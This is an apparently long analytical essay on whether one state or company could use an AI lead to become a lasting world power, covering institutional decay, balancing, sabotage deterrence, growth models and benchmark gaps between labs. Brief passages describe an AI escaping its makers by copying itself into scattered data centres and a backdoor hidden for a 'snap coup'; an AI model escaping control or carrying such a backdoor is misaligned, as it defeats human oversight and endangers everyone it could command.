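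Restoring a whole institution would be harder. A mechanic can keep a car running by replacing worn parts, but Hanson argues that firms and other adaptive systems rarely have such separable parts, because each adaptation ties more of them together. An AI restored from storage would have to work with laws, machines and other AIs that had changed since it was stored. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends frequent resets only for tasks that don't require much long-term context. For tasks that do, other AIs with less context would supervise the one doing the work. They might be able to stop it from doing anything catastrophic, but they couldn't judge its every action. The AIs that know the most about how the institution works would therefore be the hardest to reset and the most likely to accumulate rot.

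Stopping change also causes problems. An unaltered program becomes less useful as the hardware and customers around it change. In an old company, each department tells the others not to disturb existing arrangements, and Hanson calls this resistance the main cause of rot at that scale. He finds it scary that a world government might notice its agencies decaying and forbid further change. He compares the result to Shangri-la, the mythical isolated community that lives in harmony until stronger outsiders arrive.

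Callard doesn't see why this should be scary. She says that if everyone agreed to stop changing, people could keep their institutions, which would rot less. A society that is eventually conquered can still influence its conquerors, just as people still read about Socrates long after Athens declined. Hanson answers that expanding, competing societies will displace peaceful ones that rot. But under a world government, the only outside competitors would be distant aliens, so for a very long time any harm from standing still would have to come from inside the ruler's domain or from nature.

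One of Hanson's examples supports Callard's side. Programs that do arithmetic with matrices (tables of numbers) still work after decades because mathematicians have had no reason to change the definitions. A ruler with a narrow, unchanging task might resist rot in the same way, and Bostrom's machine that enforces a few background conditions is close to such a ruler. But the task would stay the same only if the ruler's subjects stopped finding new ways to threaten it, so the ruler would have to keep adapting or stop them from inventing.

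A ruler could also try to recreate competition inside its own domain. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. He also suggests that a machine singleton might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best. Hanson favours the kind of competition found in a sports tournament, where the organisers set the rules and let the teams train as they like. Such competition could renew almost everything below the ruler, but the ruler itself would face no rivals. If it let challengers replace it when it performed badly, it would give up the security that makes it a singleton.

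### A world government that works

More recently, Hanson has worried about a world government that is too competent. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that existing forms of government seem to become less competent and less accountable as they grow, and that a world government built on them would face strong resistance and probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy, a method he invented, might do better. People vote on the outcomes they want, and betting markets then indicate which policies are most likely to achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, much larger governments could become practical, perhaps even a world government.

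The fate of a world futarchy would then depend on the goal people gave it. Suppose that goal was to survive for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. Hanson thinks it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction. He blames that shrinkage on "cultural drift", in which a society's values become worse at sustaining it because there is too little competition between cultures to weed out the bad changes. If the government instead had a long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not meet, it might prevent the collapse.

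*Dangers of Competent Governance* explains why better methods of governing change Hanson's forecast of decay. He suspects that past governments left most of life to competition partly because they were bad at running it, and this weakness kept cultures evolving. A competent government could manage with much less competition, so it could pursue a harmful goal for longer before anything stopped it. It could also reverse the decay. Hanson's argument is about futarchy, but AI officials who made very large governments work well would also remove the incompetence that limited past governments.

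In October 2026 Hanson was still warning that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He expects competent governance to make some places much better adapted and others much worse, and thinks this variety would be good in the long run, though the transition might be painful. The benefit depends on having many places, so that those with good goals can outlast the rest, whereas a single world government would have to choose well the first time.

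## The view that rivals catch up or combine against a leader

Hanson expects a ruler without rivals to decay. On the third view, no leader reaches that position, because its rivals respond before it can remove them. They copy its inventions (diffusion), arm or form alliances against it (balancing), or wreck its project before it succeeds (preventive action).

### Copying the leader

People who expect a lead in AI to last usually hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect an intelligence explosion to keep widening the leader's advantage. The survey quotes a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

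Diffusion works against a lasting lead. An inventor has to work through failed attempts, whereas a copier already knows that the thing can be done, and often roughly how. Abiri (2025) uses this point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to argue against the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win the AI race. That belief makes sense only if moving faster for a while can produce a lasting lead. Its supporters point to the cost of the largest data centres, US export controls on advanced chips, and the difficulty of replacing AI built into software customers already use as reasons a lead could last.

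Abiri, a legal scholar, answers that a leader can lose its advantage in several ways. Training costs fall quickly. A model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022. Developers also give away much of their work. About two-thirds of the foundation models (large general-purpose systems) released in 2023 were open source, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked that March. Researchers change jobs, and confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets but not general know-how. Export controls may push developers who are behind to become more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model using restricted chips. It spent about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though Abiri adds that the full cost of development was probably much higher.

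Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, attacks what he calls the "singleton fallacy", the idea that one company could build AGI first and then sell everyone else access to it on its own terms. A singleton in this sense is a commercial monopoly, which is much less than Bostrom's world order. Grogan thinks the idea rested on four assumptions, all of which have failed:

- **Larger training runs would give a lasting advantage.** OpenAI gave GPT-5 less initial training than GPT-4.5 and improved it through later refinement instead.
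- **Few could afford to compete.** Grogan thinks DeepSeek's low reported cost disproved this.
- **Governments would stand by.** In February 2026 the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to lift two restrictions on how the government could use its models.
- **General intelligence would come from one huge model.** Capable systems now combine models with search, other tools and step-by-step planning.

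He concludes that several models at rough parity now compete, which is the opposite of what Anthropic's document predicted.

This is better evidence against a dominant company than against a dominant state. If governments take charge of the most powerful AI, no company will rule the world with it, but a government might. Grogan himself expects a separate, classified line of AI that the public cannot measure, and foreign rivals would presumably find it harder to copy. Hardware also spreads more slowly than software. Anyone with access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) can copy them in minutes, but *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a country's power will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its AI is. A rival that steals the leader's best model but has a tenth of its chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

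Abiri concedes that even a short lead could be valuable if it brought decisive benefits. Diffusion alone therefore cannot rule out lasting control, because a leader might use a year's advantage to stop the copying.

### Why weaker states resist the strongest

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known theory of balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, states live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can protect them. A much stronger state is dangerous whatever it intends today, since nobody could restrain it if its intentions changed. Weaker states therefore build up their own arms or ally with one another. Waltz contrasts this with a contest to lead a political party, where the losers can safely rally behind the winner, whereas a state that helps the strongest power win may be its next victim. His theory requires only that states live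 in anarchy and want to survive, not that any of them wants a balance of power.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use payoffs to show how this could work with AI. In the view they criticise, a state gets 4 if it races for AGI alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. Only the order of these numbers matters. A state whose rival is racing gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, partly because a state can influence whether its rival races. But anyone who accepts it as a reason for the United States to race must expect China to race as well. They add that if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the losers could at least resist the winner jointly and might catch up.

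Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, expects China to accept the leader's promise of non-interference once China knows it cannot win. But nobody can enforce the promise. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources in that proportion, but the second country cannot be sure that the first, now stronger, won't demand more later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

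Waltz's theory predicts that rivals will resist a would-be singleton, but not that they will succeed. A coalition can fail because each member would rather leave the work of resisting to the others, and because the leader can offer some members better terms than the rest. The theory also stops applying once a singleton exists, because it assumes anarchy, in which no authority stands above states.

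### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, also start from the premise that states have no authority above them. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so states have reason to disable a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

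Rivals would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, rivals could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A leader could bury its data centres, but building them would take three to five times as long and push total spending into the hundreds of billions. Insiders and hackers could still reach the systems inside, and rivals could attack during construction.

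The three believe that superpowers are already in this position but must work to keep it stable. Each must know what would provoke the others and that the others are ready to act. Inspections would help rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. The three also say states should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

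The safest forms of sabotage are poor deterrents. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a hacker can spoil one without leaving obvious signs. But a leader that doesn't notice an attack has no reason to change course. An open attack sends a clear warning but might start a war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States may therefore refrain from preventive action even when they know about a project and could attack it.

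Such threats would also do little against an AI that had already escaped its makers' control. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an AI that copies itself into scattered data centres, where rivals would have no single target to hit. Deterrence therefore has to work on the people who might build such an AI.

### What could end the competition

Assadi asks whether people will choose their future or competition will produce one that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Farming could therefore spread even if no one preferred it. Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop such competitive pressure and argues that none is assured.

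The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but make everyone worse off. States might form one voluntarily, though today's global bodies generally cannot use force against a state that defies them. A country could also create one by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to perhaps 95%. But if several countries accelerate at nearly the same time, perhaps none could conquer the rest. Even a coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons.

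The second condition is coordination strong enough to work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. States might one day enforce treaties with jointly built robots, if each could trust that the others had not tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest shows how hard it could be to establish that trust. Entrants had to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked sound but gave false results, and the winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

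The third is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each group ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nobody knows whether the most advanced technology will favour defence.

If competition is inescapable without at least one of these conditions, Assadi can put a lower bound on its probability:

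P(uncontrolled competition) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

He doesn't assign probabilities to the conditions. If each has an even chance of arising when the earlier ones have not, the bound is 12.5%. For the bound to fall to 1%, each would need about a 78% chance. The formula therefore makes it hard to be confident that competition will end, but it doesn't show that competition will probably continue.

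A singleton is less likely than an end to competition, because competition could also end without one. For example, a strong defensive advantage would preserve several powers side by side, as in MacAskill's lasting balance of power. But rivalry is no obstacle to a singleton if all states willingly form a world government, because they would have no reason to balance against it or sabotage it.

### When the responses come too late

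The third view fails if a leader can turn its advantage into control before copying, alliances or sabotage can take effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers what would happen if AI systems did all AI research, with perhaps 10,000 copies each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of development into a year. A rival that needed a year to copy each advance would then be ten years behind at today's pace of progress, and one that needed three months would be two and a half years behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that such a leader might keep its advantage for years, or indefinitely.

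Rivals with good AI of their own might also copy the leader faster, and theft could save them years of work, though they would have to know that the leader had something to steal.

Sabotage also requires a target that rivals can see and reach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture something like a vast government compound in the desert, which satellites would easily spot. Abiri observes that AGI development takes place inside commercial clouds, which outsiders would find extremely hard to monitor. Monitoring may become harder still as projects need less computing power, because developers could then hide them in ordinary data centres.

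Diffusion and sabotage can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If a project needs enormous data centres, it is expensive to copy, but rivals can easily find it and try to sabotage it. A project that needs few chips is hard to find, but others can copy it cheaply once its methods get out. The third view is weakest if a leader makes a major discovery in secret and can exploit it on hardware it already runs for ordinary customers. Its rivals might then see nothing unusual until it was too late. The leader might also have the best AI hackers and use them to sabotage everyone else.

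Rivals would also have to succeed every time. If they have a 90% chance of stopping each serious bid for dominance, their chance of stopping ten in a row is about 35%.

A leader that escaped all its foreign rivals could still face rivals at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* doubts that the winner of a race would be politically stable, especially if it was a democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could use it to override the government and the army in a "snap coup". An engineer or a foreign hacker might prepare for this by hiding a backdoor in the system. A successful coup would change who commanded the AI, but the state's dominance over other countries would end only if the contenders split its machines between them or destroyed much of its power in the fight.

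## Whether a lead in AI widens or closes

Rivals would find it much harder to catch up if a lead in AI grew by itself. The leading country could then pull away without attacking or sabotaging anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and treats his conclusions as tentative.

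### Growth that magnifies a lead

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow exponentially, at the same constant percentage rate, their relative size doesn't change. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

AGI could change this by letting countries turn output into labour. Today, a country that produces more can buy more machines, but it can't quickly add people to run them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use extra output to build more of them, and they would produce still more output. Davidson thinks growth would then become superexponential, meaning the percentage rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

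He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
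|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 20% | 1.8% |

The leader's share of their combined output rises from 67% to 92%. The equation gives the leader infinite output at year 50, so real growth would have to slow before then, and the size of the final gap depends on when it slows.

If a leader starts out *r* times as large as the follower, it will be 1 + (*r* − 1)*M* times as large by the time its own output has multiplied by *M*. A country with 60% of world output, facing a bloc with the other 40%, would have to grow about 200-fold to reach 99%. One that started with 51% would have to grow about 2,400-fold. A narrow lead therefore becomes overwhelming only if the economy can grow enormously before it runs into limits. Davidson finds this plausible because he thinks the most advanced technology might let both AI labour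 and physical infrastructure double within weeks.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation assumes that each country grows only from its own output. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if all the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a bloc three times as large and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

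The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and the United States might pass half alone if it led in AI. Davidson estimates that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, less than Assadi estimates, and that a similar change would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%.) Davidson thinks China might also pass 50% if it took the lead, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

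Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson does not find this objection convincing. Even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, as Davidson imagines, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it might recover quickly. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get terms that preserved its advantage.

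However, his example assumes that a break would hurt everyone equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while everyone else lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. The leader's bargaining power therefore depends on whether it can do without foreign machines more easily than foreigners can do without its AI.

### Copying what the leader invents

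Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. China and Japan grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing how performance improved with more computing at the time of use. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign developers can also train their models on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and foreign manufacturers can take apart any chip or robot they can get hold of.

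The leader's own companies would want to sell abroad. AI can supply cognitive labour, but this is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems instruct German workers on how to build robots in existing German factories. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit by charging monopoly prices, but if several competed, German companies might keep most of it.

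The American government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. The country would be giving up some wealth to gain a larger share of world output. Davidson doubts that American society would readily accept this. He thinks such a policy would be more likely if a small group had taken power in a coup, or if a bloc of allies wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step toward the second possibility.

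The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that technology would spread to rivals too slowly to matter, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI were advancing one country's technology at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers might still need months to copy a new product, and it would be obsolete by then. Rivals can hire a company's scientists today, but if AI did all the research, there would be few people to hire or spy on.

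Davidson replied that foreigners would also have AI, so copying could speed up along with invention. He added that even if they copied nothing, the leader's companies would be building the new robots in their countries. Kokotajlo answered that where the machines are doesn't determine who benefits from them, since European colonisers also built mines and railways abroad. He also argued that an AI six months behind the best would be little help with copying if the leader had gained those six months during an intelligence explosion. Davidson agreed that this was quite plausible.

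Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about what would happen next. Davidson thinks the burst of software progress might run out, leaving years of industrial expansion in which other countries would have comparable AI and time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the software progress and the industrial expansion to overlap, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before anyone else caught up in AI.

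How fast factories and robots can reproduce themselves is therefore crucial. A country with a fifth of the world's physical capital would have to double it twice to own half, even if everyone else stood still. To do this within six months, it would need a doubling time of three months. With a doubling time of one year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, six months would raise its share from 20% to only 26%. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if an explosion in software comes first.

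The task is even harder for a single company. Davidson imagines a company that monopolises the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. He considers this unlikely but "strikingly plausible", partly because a company can more easily refuse trades that help its rivals than a country can. The company would also need to keep its own government from intervening.

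### The danger of setting a precedent

The last objection applies Bostrom's argument about conspirators to trade. Countries might refuse to join a bloc that planned to outgrow the rest of the world, because some members could later outgrow the others in the same way. Davidson answers that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He puts more weight on the replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

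The reply about government is the stronger of the two, because allies who united against authoritarian countries might have less reason to stay together once those countries no longer mattered, while a national government would still have its police and courts.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. Even if it did, other countries could catch up once the leader had reached the limits of technology, unless it had seized the resources of the solar system by then.

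### The official case for a second Great Divergence

Historians use the name "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI will cause another. According to CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence*, the Council thinks this is likely under current trends and expects the United States to benefit most.

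Part of the economists' evidence is that private investors put more than $470 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2024, compared with about $50 billion in the whole European Union. The economists also collect forecasts of how much AI will raise output, the lowest of which are about 1% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% over the same period, and a study by Aldasoro and colleagues gives 20 to 45% for the United States.

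None of the gains in these forecasts would bring the United States close to dominance. If AI raised American output by 45% and left other countries' output unchanged, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%, well short of the half that Davidson thinks a leader needs. A 7% gain would raise the share to just over 26%.

The forecasts are this modest because they assume that AI can replace only some human labour. The Council of Economic Advisers largely leaves AGI out of its analysis, but it cites a 2001 paper by Hanson in which machines able to do every human task raise economic growth to 45% a year. If the United States alone grew that fast while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would pass half of world output in a little over three years. The Council's analysis therefore supports the claim that the gap in wealth will widen, but the case for dominance depends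 on AGI.

The policies in the paper also conflict with each other. The Trump administration wants to establish dominance by exporting American technology, and it has formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains with countries including Japan and Qatar. Exports would earn money and might make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they would also spread the technology. Davidson thinks a country must prevent that spread if it is to outgrow everyone else. A partnership that kept the technology among its members would fit his argument better, though the whole bloc would then pull ahead, rather than the United States alone.

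### What a few months' lead is worth

People often measure a lead in AI by time, for example by saying that one developer is four months behind another. The gap in capability then depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

| Lag | Capability doubles yearly | Doubles every four months | Doubles monthly |
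|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.12 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

A follower could therefore copy every advance exactly four months later and still become much weaker relative to the leader. Suppose the leader's capability takes a year to double at first, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The follower starts with about 80% of the leader's capability, but has about 65% after five years and only about 15% after nine.

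In Davidson's equation, too, the ratio between the leader's output and the follower's can grow while the time lag between them stays constant. In the example with starting outputs of 2 and 1, the follower takes 50 years to reach the leader's starting output. It stays 50 years behind on the same curve while the ratio rises from 2 to 11. To keep the ratio constant, a follower would have to shorten its lag as growth sped up.

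"Capability" in these calculations means a quantity that can sensibly double, such as the amount of research a country's AI can do in a month. Test scores are harder to interpret, because a model that scores twice as high on an exam isn't necessarily twice as useful. Doubling a country's research doesn't necessarily double its power either.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the easiest followers to measure. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It once put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points. Its more recent figure, for models since January 2026, is four months, or 8 points, which it says is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This change is small, and an average over a few releases can easily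 move by a month.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and measured how long before each open-weight release a public proprietary model had first reached the same score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way rises by a day each day and drops when a good enough new open-weight model appears, so one reading is weak evidence about the trend.

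These figures also show only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower may take more or less time than that to reach the leader's current level. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 on Raschka's chosen index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If open-weight developers take more than 93 days to reach 368, their lag will increase.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, which matters more for a contest between states. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. It performed like a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, and like one from the previous November on longer exercises in simulated networks. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with the gap of six to ten months that AISI had measured earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing body, agreed that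 GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Since Epoch and AISI use different tests, this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. A follower half a year behind can still be dangerous. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using attacks it worked out from security patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A ruler that needs to be safe from every attack would have to worry about a rival like this.

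Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American efforts to slow their developers provide a small test of whether a leader can block diffusion. The United States has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that these measures could widen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to as much as nine. It also puts the best Chinese model at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Western one at 65, but the index's makers had recently changed its methods in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models.

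The gap in hardware, which limits how many copies of a model a country can run, is larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, compared with about 10% for China. The amount of new capacity that companies install is doubling about every nine months. If these shares hold, the United States will keep a lead of about seven to one, even as China's total computing power grows.

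### Who is in front, and what they keep private

No leading AI company has stayed ahead for long. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's model at the top of Epoch's index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that by 23 October 2026 the OpenAI model was sharing first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the lead than any Google model had been since February. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174.

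Small differences on this index mean little. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in one report and 166 in another, and it has since revised its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the revision. The leader also depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, it led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

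Other rankings are similarly close. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month, thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its most expensive setting, and that at the next setting down the top models were tied at 62.

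This rivalry makes it unlikely that one company will soon pull far ahead. Like Grogan's evidence, the rivalry is a weaker argument against a state becoming dominant, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American and their government could take over and combine their best models and computers.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies restrict or withhold. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use it. A comparison of Fable 5.2 with an open-weight model may therefore understate what Anthropic and its approved customers can do.

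Raschka points out that companies may have reached their public scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Fable 5.1 internally for three months before releasing it, the 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about five months. But followers may also have better models than those they release openly. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, is available only as a paid service, so measures of open-weight models leave it out. The true gap between the best American and Chinese systems could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one.

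### Whether AI research speeds itself up

An intelligence explosion would make a lead of a few months much more valuable, because progress would be superexponential even before robots transformed the rest of the economy.

So far there is limited evidence that AI progress is starting to speed itself up in this way. Epoch gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation. Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet do so. This shows that people are still necessary, but AI may already be making them faster. The work left to people would limit the gain. If AI did half of a researcher's work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work.

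Fable 5.2's record score is also higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. That is consistent with an acceleration, but one model can beat a trend for many reasons, and developers' computing power has also been growing quickly. A better sign of feedback would be a series of models that each beat the trend by more than the last, without a matching increase in computing power or human staff.

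If leaders were already benefiting from strong feedback and keeping the benefit to themselves, followers should be falling further behind in capability even when their lag in months stays the same. Epoch's averages show the capability gap growing only slightly, from 7 points to 8. One possible reason is that companies sell access to their best public models, so competitors can use them in their own research almost immediately. A leader that wanted to benefit alone would have to keep its best research model private and forgo the revenue from selling it. Public rankings would then not include the model that was widening the lead.

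## Whether leading states are held in check or overtaken

Many states have held large leads in wealth, technology or arms, but none has turned its lead into lasting rule of the world. A hegemon is a state much stronger than any other in its international system, though it does not necessarily rule the others. Some hegemons lost their position because weaker states resisted them, and others because a rival outgrew them. A few conquered every rival within reach and then fell to their own subjects. An AI leader might not face the same pressures, so the reasons for these failures matter more than their number.

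### Why leaders lose ground

Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) attributes decline mainly to the rising costs of dominance. A dominant state protects an international order and profits from it through tribute, trade or investment. Over time its rivals grow stronger and more numerous, so it has to spend more to stay ahead, and eventually protection costs more than dominance brings in. Its allies add to the burden by leaving it most of the bill, because they know it will defend the order anyway. Athens complained of this in the fifth century BC, and the American Revolution began when Britain tried to make its colonists pay more towards their own defence.

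A leading state's techniques spread to others. Mongol horsemen learned metalworking from the Chinese, which helped them conquer China. Gilpin thinks states can slow this spread but cannot prevent it in the long run, whether the technology is "Greek fire", the Byzantine Empire's incendiary weapon, or the electronic computer. Latecomers also have fewer old industries to protect.

The leader's own society also becomes more expensive to run. Growth slows as the economy matures, citizens expect to consume more, and the army has to offer higher pay to attract recruits. The government must then choose between defence, consumption and investment. In the seventeenth century the Dutch taxed land to pay for fleets and armies, which raised food prices. Workers demanded higher wages, Dutch goods became less competitive, and Britain eventually overtook the Netherlands.

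Dominance can become unaffordable if the cost of protection grows even slightly faster than national income. If protection takes 5% of income and its cost grows one percentage point a year faster than income, it will take 10% after about 70 years and 40% after about 210. But the cost need not keep growing faster than income. Gilpin observes that defence has taken a smaller share of income in modern times than in earlier ones, and that Britain renewed its economy several times over three centuries. He describes a recurring pattern and does not claim to have found a law that predicts when a state will fall.

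The historian Paul Kennedy made a related argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), using the term "imperial overstretch" for when a state's commitments abroad outgrow the economy that has to pay for them. *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) recalls that Gilpin and Kennedy both doubted American hegemony in the 1980s. But the Soviet Union collapsed first, and the Alexander Hamilton Society notes that critics fault Kennedy's book for misjudging the late Cold War. Chan, in *Looking for Balance*, blames the Soviet collapse on the heavy cost of its armed forces and alliances. That fits Kennedy's mechanism, but the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower, and its collapse left the United States without an equal.

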